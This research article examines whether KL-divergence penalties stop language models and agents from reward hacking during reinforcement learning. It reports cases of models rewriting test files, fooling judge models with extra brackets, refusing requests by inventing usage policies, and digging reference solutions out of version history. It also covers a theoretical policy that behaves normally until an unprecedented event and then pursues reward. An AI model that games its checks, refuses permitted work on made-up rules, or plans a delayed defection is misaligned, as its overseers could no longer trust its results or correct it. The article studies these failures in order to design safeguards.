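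If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the base model, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, where c can be any positive number. Those responses each score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

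The table shows how much divergence is needed to gain at least 10 units of reward from errors larger than t, for a heavy tail of t⁻² and a light tail of e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Probability needed | KL with tail t⁻², nats | KL with tail e⁻ᵗ, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

When reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy does best by shifting toward more extreme errors and exploiting them less often. When the tail is exponential, shifting toward more extreme errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given average gain. A normal distribution is stricter still, since an average gain of 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

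Kwa and colleagues also prove that when a reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL limits how far its average can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as KL does. Together, the two results explain the catastrophe in the paper's title. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while its true reward is barely higher than the base model's. The true reward won't fall far either, provided that very bad outcomes are also light-tailed.

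With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because the reward can grow without limit while the divergence stays close to zero. The result of a real run therefore depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which would allow true quality to improve. They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a controller that holds KL at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy with a fixed amount of KL gains more by giving up quality and making its hacks more extreme than by hacking less often. They consider this outcome likely but do not prove it.

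The positive result assumes that the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that true reward has no upper limit. Lowering β towards zero then raises the average true reward without limit. This is because the tilt, exp[(true + error)/β], equals exp(true/β) times exp(error/β), so it acts on the true reward as it would if there were no error. The tails must be thin enough for the tilted distribution to exist. A bell curve meets this condition at every β, but the tail e⁻ᵗ meets it only when β is above 1.

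The weak assumption is that errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error. Selecting for higher and higher proxy scores then picks middling responses with errors that inflate their scores, and true quality stops improving.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

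Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The scores on the Llama text are the better guide because a real base model writes text, not random tokens.

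Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of responses would create a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Always answering from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses would create the same divergence.

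If errors in reward models are light-tailed, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true quality, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards succeeds.

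The measurements are reassuring about infinite rewards but much less so about ordinary faults. A fault that appears in 1 in 100,000 of the base model's responses would probably not appear among 16,000 samples, yet a policy could show it in half of its responses while diverging from the base model by only 5.1 nats. A pass/fail test gives a bounded reward, which rules out the catastrophe in the theorem, but a policy can still learn to cheat on the test every time.

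### Capping every behaviour

A developer can limit how many times more likely any response becomes, instead of limiting an average. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this, called quantilisation, which the institute summarised in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the base distribution's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q.

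The quantiliser makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for any hidden measure of harm that is never negative. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward.

With q = 0.01, the divergence from the base model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 of the base model's responses stays below 1 in 100. A plain KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow the same fault in up to 57% of responses.

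The running example shows a similar gap. Let C again be worthless but score 3. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives C 10% of the time and B 90%, so its average true reward is 0.90 and its divergence is 1.25 nats. At β = 0.62, the tilted distribution has the same divergence but gives C 37% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.43. Its average proxy reward is higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.20 for the quantiliser.

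The cap applies to whole classes of responses as well as single ones. A reader commenting on *explained simply quantilizers* worries that a clever system could produce thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This wouldn't evade the cap, because all the variations together can be at most 1/q times as likely as they were together under the base model.

Best-of-n sampling is a rough quantiliser, since it makes no response more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. A fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses appears among the candidates about 1% of the time when n = 100, and 99.8% of the time when n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used.

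Quantilisation has its own drawbacks. Sampling from the top 1% takes around a hundred draws for each response, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this adds so little optimisation that a larger model would probably be a better use of resources. The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution. C makes up 1% of the base model's responses, so at q = 0.01 the quantiliser would give only C. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

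The guarantee also assumes that whatever the reward leaves out can only do harm. The essay *when to use quantilization* considers two other cases. If hidden effects could be enormously good or bad, a quantiliser might drop a rare action that provides most of the benefit, and only copying the base distribution keeps any guarantee. If hidden losses are bounded, taking the highest-scoring action may be better than quantilising.

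A limit on divergence can't fix a faulty safety filter either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies best-of-n with a learned safety filter that passes some unsafe responses. As n grows, one of these responses becomes more likely to outrank every safe candidate. Coverage measures how much more likely the selected responses are than under the base model. Controlling it keeps the harm below a limit that doesn't grow with n, but the filter still passes some unsafe responses.

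### Faults that score no better than honest work

In the running example, the policy favours C because C scores 3 and B scores 1. If the designers capped every reward at 1, C would make up at most about 3% of the optimal policy's responses, however weak the penalty.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to pass/fail rewards that accept some wrong answers. On each prompt, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones, at every β. If the base model is right in 10% of its attempts and cheats in 1 in 10,000, cheating makes up 0.1% of the optimal policy's accepted answers. If the base model cheats at the same rate but is right only once in 10,000 attempts, cheating makes up half of them, and if it is never right, all of them. The optimal policy should therefore cheat most on the problems that the base model can't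 solve.

With a pass/fail reward, the tilt raises the probability of every accepted answer, so correct answers can't become rarer at this optimum. The penalised objective therefore has a fairly safe solution, but training may not find it.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems and tracked the probability it assigned to each of the 100 possible two-digit answers. Their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

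Without a penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed across problems. When all problems had the same wrong answer, it averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. Results were much worse under other training settings. The share rose by 66 percentage points with GRPO, a standard algorithm for verifiable rewards, and reached 100% with plain gradient descent.

The number of problems that share a wrong answer matters because all the problems train the same weights. When one problem's checker wrongly accepts "73", training makes "73" more likely on the other problems too. Training on problems that reject it makes it less likely again. A cheat that works on only a few problems therefore tends to disappear, while one that works on every problem keeps being reinforced. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing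 the wrong answer no longer mattered.

A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's ratio, as the theory predicts. When the wrong answers differed, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the share of accepted answers that were wrong to its starting level and reduced accuracy to 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty. The same pull should help when training would otherwise amplify a cheat.

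Fixing the checker could make a large difference in these experiments if the fix addressed the right errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared gave higher accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at another. Their network has only about 100,000 parameters, and they planted the faults themselves, so the effects may not be the same size in language models.

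### Penalties tested on models that hack

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives language models a task with a cheat that works on every problem. The model must combine numbers to reach a target and return a solution file and an unchanged test file, but it can also pass by rewriting the test. Several Qwen models started cheating when their honest performance stopped improving or began to fall.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used this task to test the penalty. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating, and then ran reinforcement learning with β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every setting. They attribute this to KL being computed token by token, because a response that cheats can share most of its tokens with one that doesn't.

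The small size of the penalty explains part of the result without that argument. If the reference model cheated 10% of the time, as in its demonstrations, then a model that always cheats diverges from it by 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.023 from a reward of 1.

But the weak penalty can't be the whole explanation. The model could solve about 20% of the problems honestly before reinforcement learning, and the optimal policy would have kept at least that rate at any β. The trained policies solved at most 4% honestly, so they did worse than the optimum of their own objective. Li and colleagues suggest that shared weights amplify cheats that work on every problem, such as editing the test file, but they haven't tested this on language models.

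Damani and colleagues did succeed with a second model, trained to distinguish the policy's outputs from the demonstrations. They multiplied the pass/fail reward by this model's estimated probability that a response was a demonstration. Honest accuracy reached 60%. Cheating rose briefly and then fell to about 1%, presumably because frequent cheating made the policy's outputs easy to recognise. This method is also a way of keeping the policy close to a reference distribution, but it compares whole outputs and adapts as the policy changes.

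Penalties have also failed against learned judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate a stronger model's scores, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against it. They tested the policy with no penalty and with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The stronger model's ratings showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Their algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, so even at β = 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence. That is more than enough divergence for a fault found in 1 in 10,000 responses to spread to all of them.

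Another of their experiments, run without a penalty, shows that an evaluation by a stronger judge can miss hacking altogether. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and then praise their own refusal. The stronger model also gave these responses high scores. On a public creative-writing benchmark, one policy trained this way scored about 90%, ahead of several leading models of the time.

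Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty made a very large difference in one case. They trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems and scored the answers either with an exact check or with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that was given the correct answer. Policies trained without the penalty learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. The table gives true accuracy in percent.

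| Training | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Exact check, 0.5B policy | Exact check, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |

The larger policy reached 56% accuracy with the penalty and 2% without it. Before training, it already solved over a third of the problems, so it had honest responses that the judge would score highly and that were presumably far more common than strings of brackets. The smaller policy started at 3%, and the penalty helped it much less. This pattern fits the theory, though two model sizes are weak evidence and the 1.5B results come from single runs. When the check was exact, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points. Gradient regularisation beat the penalty in all four settings.

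*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarising task. Larger values kept the policy closer to its reference but also limited its exploration. A method that instead suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak in gold reward at a moderate divergence. The paper attributes this to β controlling only how far the policy moves, not the direction.

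### When a limit on divergence prevents hacking

A fixed limit on divergence prevents hacking only if it is smaller than the divergence that hacking requires, and such limits are often too tight to be useful. If the base model produces a fault in one of every million responses, keeping that fault below 10% of responses takes a limit of 1.06 nats. Under that limit, a base model that is right 10% of the time could never be trained to be right every time, because that requires a divergence of 2.3 nats.

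A penalty is more likely to prevent reward hacking when honest work earns about as much as cheating and the base model does honest work far more often. Designers can cap the reward at the level good work earns, so that exploiting a fault in the reward earns nothing extra. They can also break hard problems into steps or start from a more capable model, so that honest successes are common enough to learn from. They need to set β large enough relative to the rewards to matter, and to track honest success during training, because a policy can end up well below the optimum.

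A limit on divergence also works only if the reference model rarely cheats. If that model was fine-tuned on demonstrations that cheat, later training can increase cheating with little divergence. A developer can look for faults before training by sampling from the reference model and reading its highest-scoring responses. About 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Closing a loophole found this way is safer than relying on β to penalize its use enough, especially if the same loophole works on every prompt.

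## Does the limit still protect when a model acts over many steps?

The examples so far treat a response as a single choice with one reward. Developers also train models as agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes how, in this kind of training, text from outside the model, such as a tool's output or a user's follow-up question, enters the context between the model's actions. Each action therefore affects the situations the model meets later.

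A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model one token at a time, always in the situation the policy has already reached. Suppose an agent deletes a project's tests. The penalty applies to the deletion only when the agent gives the command. After that, it compares the agent's behaviour with what the reference model would do in a project that has no tests.

### How small differences add up

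*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the expected divergences at each token add up over a sequence. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to long tasks and shows that if the divergence at each token is at most δ, the contexts the two models have reached by token t can differ by up to (t − 1)δ. A few nats are enough to make a rare fault common, and a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1 nat over a 100-token answer but 500 nats over an agent's run of 50,000 tokens.

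Actions that an agent can't undo make this worse. Suppose the reference model has a 0.01% chance of overwriting the only copy of a file at each of 1,000 steps, and training raises this to 0.1%. The divergence is 0.0014 nats per step, which few developers would notice, but the chance of losing the file by the end of the run rises from 10% to 63%.

A limit on the total divergence over a whole run gives some protection, because the outcomes of two policies can't diverge by more than their complete runs do. The previous section's figures for how much divergence rare behaviour requires therefore still apply. But useful learning also adds to the total. An agent that makes slightly better choices at each of 10,000 steps may diverge by hundreds of nats without doing anything dangerous, and a limit loose enough to allow this would easily allow a few harmful actions too.

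### Fluent text and bad plans

Limiting changes to each action may still help. Reinforcement learning systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well in games, and language models seemed to do this less. Changes in training methods may partly explain this. Newer algorithms compare an action with what the policy normally achieves in the same situation, move probability from worse actions to better ones, and limit how far the distribution over actions shifts. If so, an agent told to reduce a server's error count won't delete the error log unless it has already tried something similar in training and scored well. However, this argument relies partly on trust regions, which limit each update but not the total change. Developers would also ideally limit changes in outcomes rather than actions.

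One counterargument is that a KL penalty mainly constrains individual sentences. It keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to limit long-term plans, so a model can write several pages of excellent prose that lead up to a blatant reward hack.

A coding agent can hack its task through steps that are each ordinary. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that, during training, an agent obtained the reference solution by searching the project's version history, downloading the source code from GitHub, or installing the published package. Programmers use these commands every day, so a reference model would give each of them a reasonable probability. The developers added safeguards against these shortcuts.

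A penalty on each token can favour small changes to the text that have large effects. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that earn reward by agreeing with the most common answer among several attempts. Changing only the final answer earns the same reward as changing the whole chain of reasoning but incurs a much smaller penalty, so the policy with the lowest penalty for that reward keeps the reference model's reasoning and changes the answer.

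Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern in practice. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four open models on programming problems with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but with the penalty weight β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, the models learned to use them in most runs. In follow-up runs by Golechha and colleagues in June 2026, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty consistently wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. The penalty contributed only about 2–3% of the total loss, so these runs don't show what a strong penalty would do.

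*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested stronger penalties on coding tasks. Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under one system prompt. A heavier penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the model had learned little of what the training was meant to teach.

The premise of the hopeful case has also weakened. According to the essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found hacks by accident, but recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and then carry out multi-step hacks.

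### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

If the trouble lies in which states the policy reaches, a developer could penalise that directly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops this idea from a definition of reward hacking. A proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition requires the correlation because training on the exact opposite of what the designers want would also lower true reward, but nobody would call that reward a proxy.

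One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive as people do. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in human driving was no evidence that higher speeds would mean shorter commutes under this policy.

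Laidlaw and colleagues describe where a policy goes by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of its occupancy measure μ(s, a) times the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under every reward function.

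Their main theorem gives a lower bound on true reward:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μ_policy/μ_reference over the states and actions that the policy visits, minus 1. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variation that the true reward doesn't explain. It is zero when the correlation is perfect, so the penalty disappears.

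To prove the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the amplification factor for reward-model errors, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

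The running example illustrates the bound. Suppose again that C is worthless but scores 3, while B is worth 1. The correlation under the base model is then 0.82, which would please most developers. Because the example has only one step, the occupancy measure is just the probability of each response.

| β | KL, nats | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
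| 1 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 33.8 | 1.75 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 4.51 | 97.0 | 2.66 | −0.286 | −0.280 |

At β = 0.25, the policy is worse than the base model, so it is hacking the reward by this definition. In general, a negative bound means only that improvement over the base model is no longer guaranteed.

Based on the theorem, a developer could maximise the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). If the bound is above zero, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r below 1, there are cases where the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does things the reference policy never does. The value of r also depends on the true reward, which the developer can't observe.

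### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence per action cannot guarantee an improvement, whatever the strength of the penalty, for a broad family of divergences. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state. At each step, the policy may move from the good state to the bad one, which it can never leave. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, but it matches the true reward often enough elsewhere to count as a proxy.

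Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of slipping from a good state into a bad one, a new policy has a 0.2% chance, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The share of time spent in the bad state rises from a half to two thirds, but the divergence while the policy is in the good state is only 0.0004 nats per step. With longer episodes and rarer slips, the divergence per step can become arbitrarily small while the harm stays the same. This result depends on averaging the divergence over steps. The total over the run stays at about 0.13 nats.

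For a chatbot that writes a single response, the total KL over actions equals the KL between occupancy measures, because the state is the tokens written so far. They are also equal for an agent if "state" means its whole transcript, since the tools respond the same way to the fine-tuned and base models. The two KLs differ when "state" means the condition of something outside the transcript, such as the files on a disk or a patient's blood sugar.

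In one of their experiments, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looks very similar to it action by action, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

The other experiments cover the traffic simulator, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, a chatbot, and a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the pandemic, the proxy leaves out political downsides. The chatbot is trained against a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. To compute the occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its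 output to estimate μ_policy/μ_reference. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
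| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions, but the penalties differed in how much they let the policies learn. In the glucose task, penalties on actions left the policy no better than its reference, while penalties on occupancy brought it most of the way to a policy trained on the true reward. The differences were small in the traffic and chatbot tasks, and in the pandemic task even the best method remained far below what was possible with the true reward. Switching from actions to occupancy helped more consistently than switching from KL to χ².

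These comparisons favour every method somewhat, since choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point this out and instead train against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. With the proxy rescaled as in the proof, their bound on the true gain, in units of σ_true, is

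r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the running example, this matches the actual gain at all three values of β. Because the example has only three responses, only two true rewards fit the means, spreads and correlation, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also found a weakness in the earlier method. Its second network received too few updates to estimate the occupancy ratio well, so the policy still reached states that the reference policy had never visited, where the penalty should have been enormous. Training that network more thoroughly greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network flagged no unfamiliar states, but the researchers suspect it may have missed some. A guarantee about occupancy depends on an accurate estimate of where the policy goes, which is hardest to get for rare states.

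### Closeness to an imitator

Laidlaw and colleagues take the reference policy's behaviour as the standard. But when the reference policy is a pretrained language model, it approximates the people who wrote its training text. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether keeping a policy close to such a model also keeps it close to the people that model imitates.

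KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two places near a third can't be far from each other. Their proof uses a coin. Suppose trusted people never produce heads, while the imitator produces heads once in 200 tosses. Then KL(people‖imitator) is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. If the policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the people never do. Making heads rarer brings KL(people‖imitator) as close to zero as one likes, while KL(policy‖people) stays infinite.

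Training an imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), which barely penalizes the imitator for assigning a small probability to actions people would never take. In reinforcement learning, the policy can then make those actions common while incurring only a modest penalty.

### Unprecedented events

The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator considers every computable model of the demonstrators, gives a model whose program is n bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates these weights on the data by Bayes' rule.

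After an event E happens for the first time, for any reward level below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds it and whose total divergence from the imitator over all remaining steps is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. Δ is the combined length, in bits, of four programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognises E, one that specifies the number that determines when the search for a good policy stops, and one of fixed length that runs the search.

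The proof pairs any model of the demonstrators with a second model that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward. The second model's program is only Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. Because E has never happened, the two models have made identical predictions, and the data has not changed the ratio of their weights. When E happens, reward-seeking models therefore hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight. A policy that pursues reward from then on is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce its actions, and the logarithm of that factor is the bound.

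Such a policy can behave like the imitator for as long as it needs to without adding any KL divergence, then use its whole KL allowance when something new happens. If Δ is 500 bits, the added divergence is at most about 350 nats. That would be a lot for a single answer, but over 500,000 tokens it averages less than 0.001 nats per token.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly. Reaching a particular time step for the first time is one such event. Step one billion takes very little code to describe, while most numbers of that size need all their digits, and there is always a later step that is also simple to describe. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened therefore grows more slowly than log t, log log t, or any other computable function of time t that increases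 without bound. Even a million times more data would hardly let a developer loosen the limit.

Limiting total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, instead of KL divergence would be worse even with a perfect imitator. The optimal policy would move as much probability as the limit allowed onto reward-maximising actions. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base model gives zero probability.

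### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

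Researchers first tried an ordinary penalty per token but couldn't find a workable strength. Either the policy learned a rewarding strategy despite the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher's first few empty replies used much of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them because they fit the pattern of the conversation, so continuing used almost none of the limit. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only some of the time.

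Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, the rarity that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

Lengthening episodes to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85%.

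The experiment supports the claim that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence and then stay there. It doesn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, or whether a policy would wait for an unprecedented event. The policy was a single trained layer on top of Mixtral. The researchers trained it in seven runs and discarded one because it had learned too little.

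### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps the most credible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator refers the decision to a person.

Suppose three credible models disagree about the running example:

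| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | |
| Model 2 | 0.75 | 0.245 | 0.005 | |
| Model 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the true demonstrator is among the credible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. In the example, any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator must avoid C, because one credible model gives C zero probability.

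Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. A set of separately trained models could approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the set includes every important possibility.

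One reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that anyone who can work out how past rewards apply to a new situation can probably work out what normal behaviour would be there too. The first reader answered that rewards can be extended further, because a person might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and promise only performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic.

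Someone in the same discussion also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to summaries of the agent's actions as well as to its tokens. A silent teacher looks odd in a summary even when each silence is predictable. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, and a summary of useful but unusual work might look just as odd.

*MONA* (2025) aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking without limiting the model's distance from a reference. It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps later steps. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a hack that succeeds at a later step, unless the overseer approves of the setup. Hacks within a single step remain possible, and the agent's foresight depends largely on the overseer's.

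### How much do the idealisations matter?

The theorem on unprecedented events assumes an imitator that gives weight to every computable possibility. A neural network may give far less weight to "behave normally until E, then pursue reward", in which case switching to that behaviour would require a larger KL divergence than the theorem's bound. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there may also appear as predictors improve. The Mixtral result makes this plausible for simple behaviours but provides little evidence about long, competent plans.

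The assumption of a lifetime budget favours the developers. Most training software penalises divergence on each token but sets no cap on the total, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of divergence. However, 350 nats is a loose upper limit for an agent that runs for only a few hundred tokens, and a budget of 5 or 10 nats could still exclude the policy in the proof.

The theorem also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit. Training would have to produce an agent capable enough to find a near-optimal plan and recognise when to act on it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the agent has already tried, so a plan that begins only after an unprecedented event is hard to learn directly. But an agent that had learned to reason about its reward in general wouldn't need to have practised the plan, and recent models' deliberate reward hacking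 is a step in that direction.

### What an agent's anchor needs

Developers need to set the limit for an agent's whole run, and to reduce the allowance per token as runs get longer. They should also give the agent few actions that it can't undo, since a step that uses little of the allowance can still determine everything that follows. Where they can name the states that matter, such as which files have changed or which accounts the agent can access, they can compare how often the policy and the reference model reach them. This detects drift that isn't visible in any single action, provided the reference model reaches those states often enough to estimate the ratio between the two frequencies.

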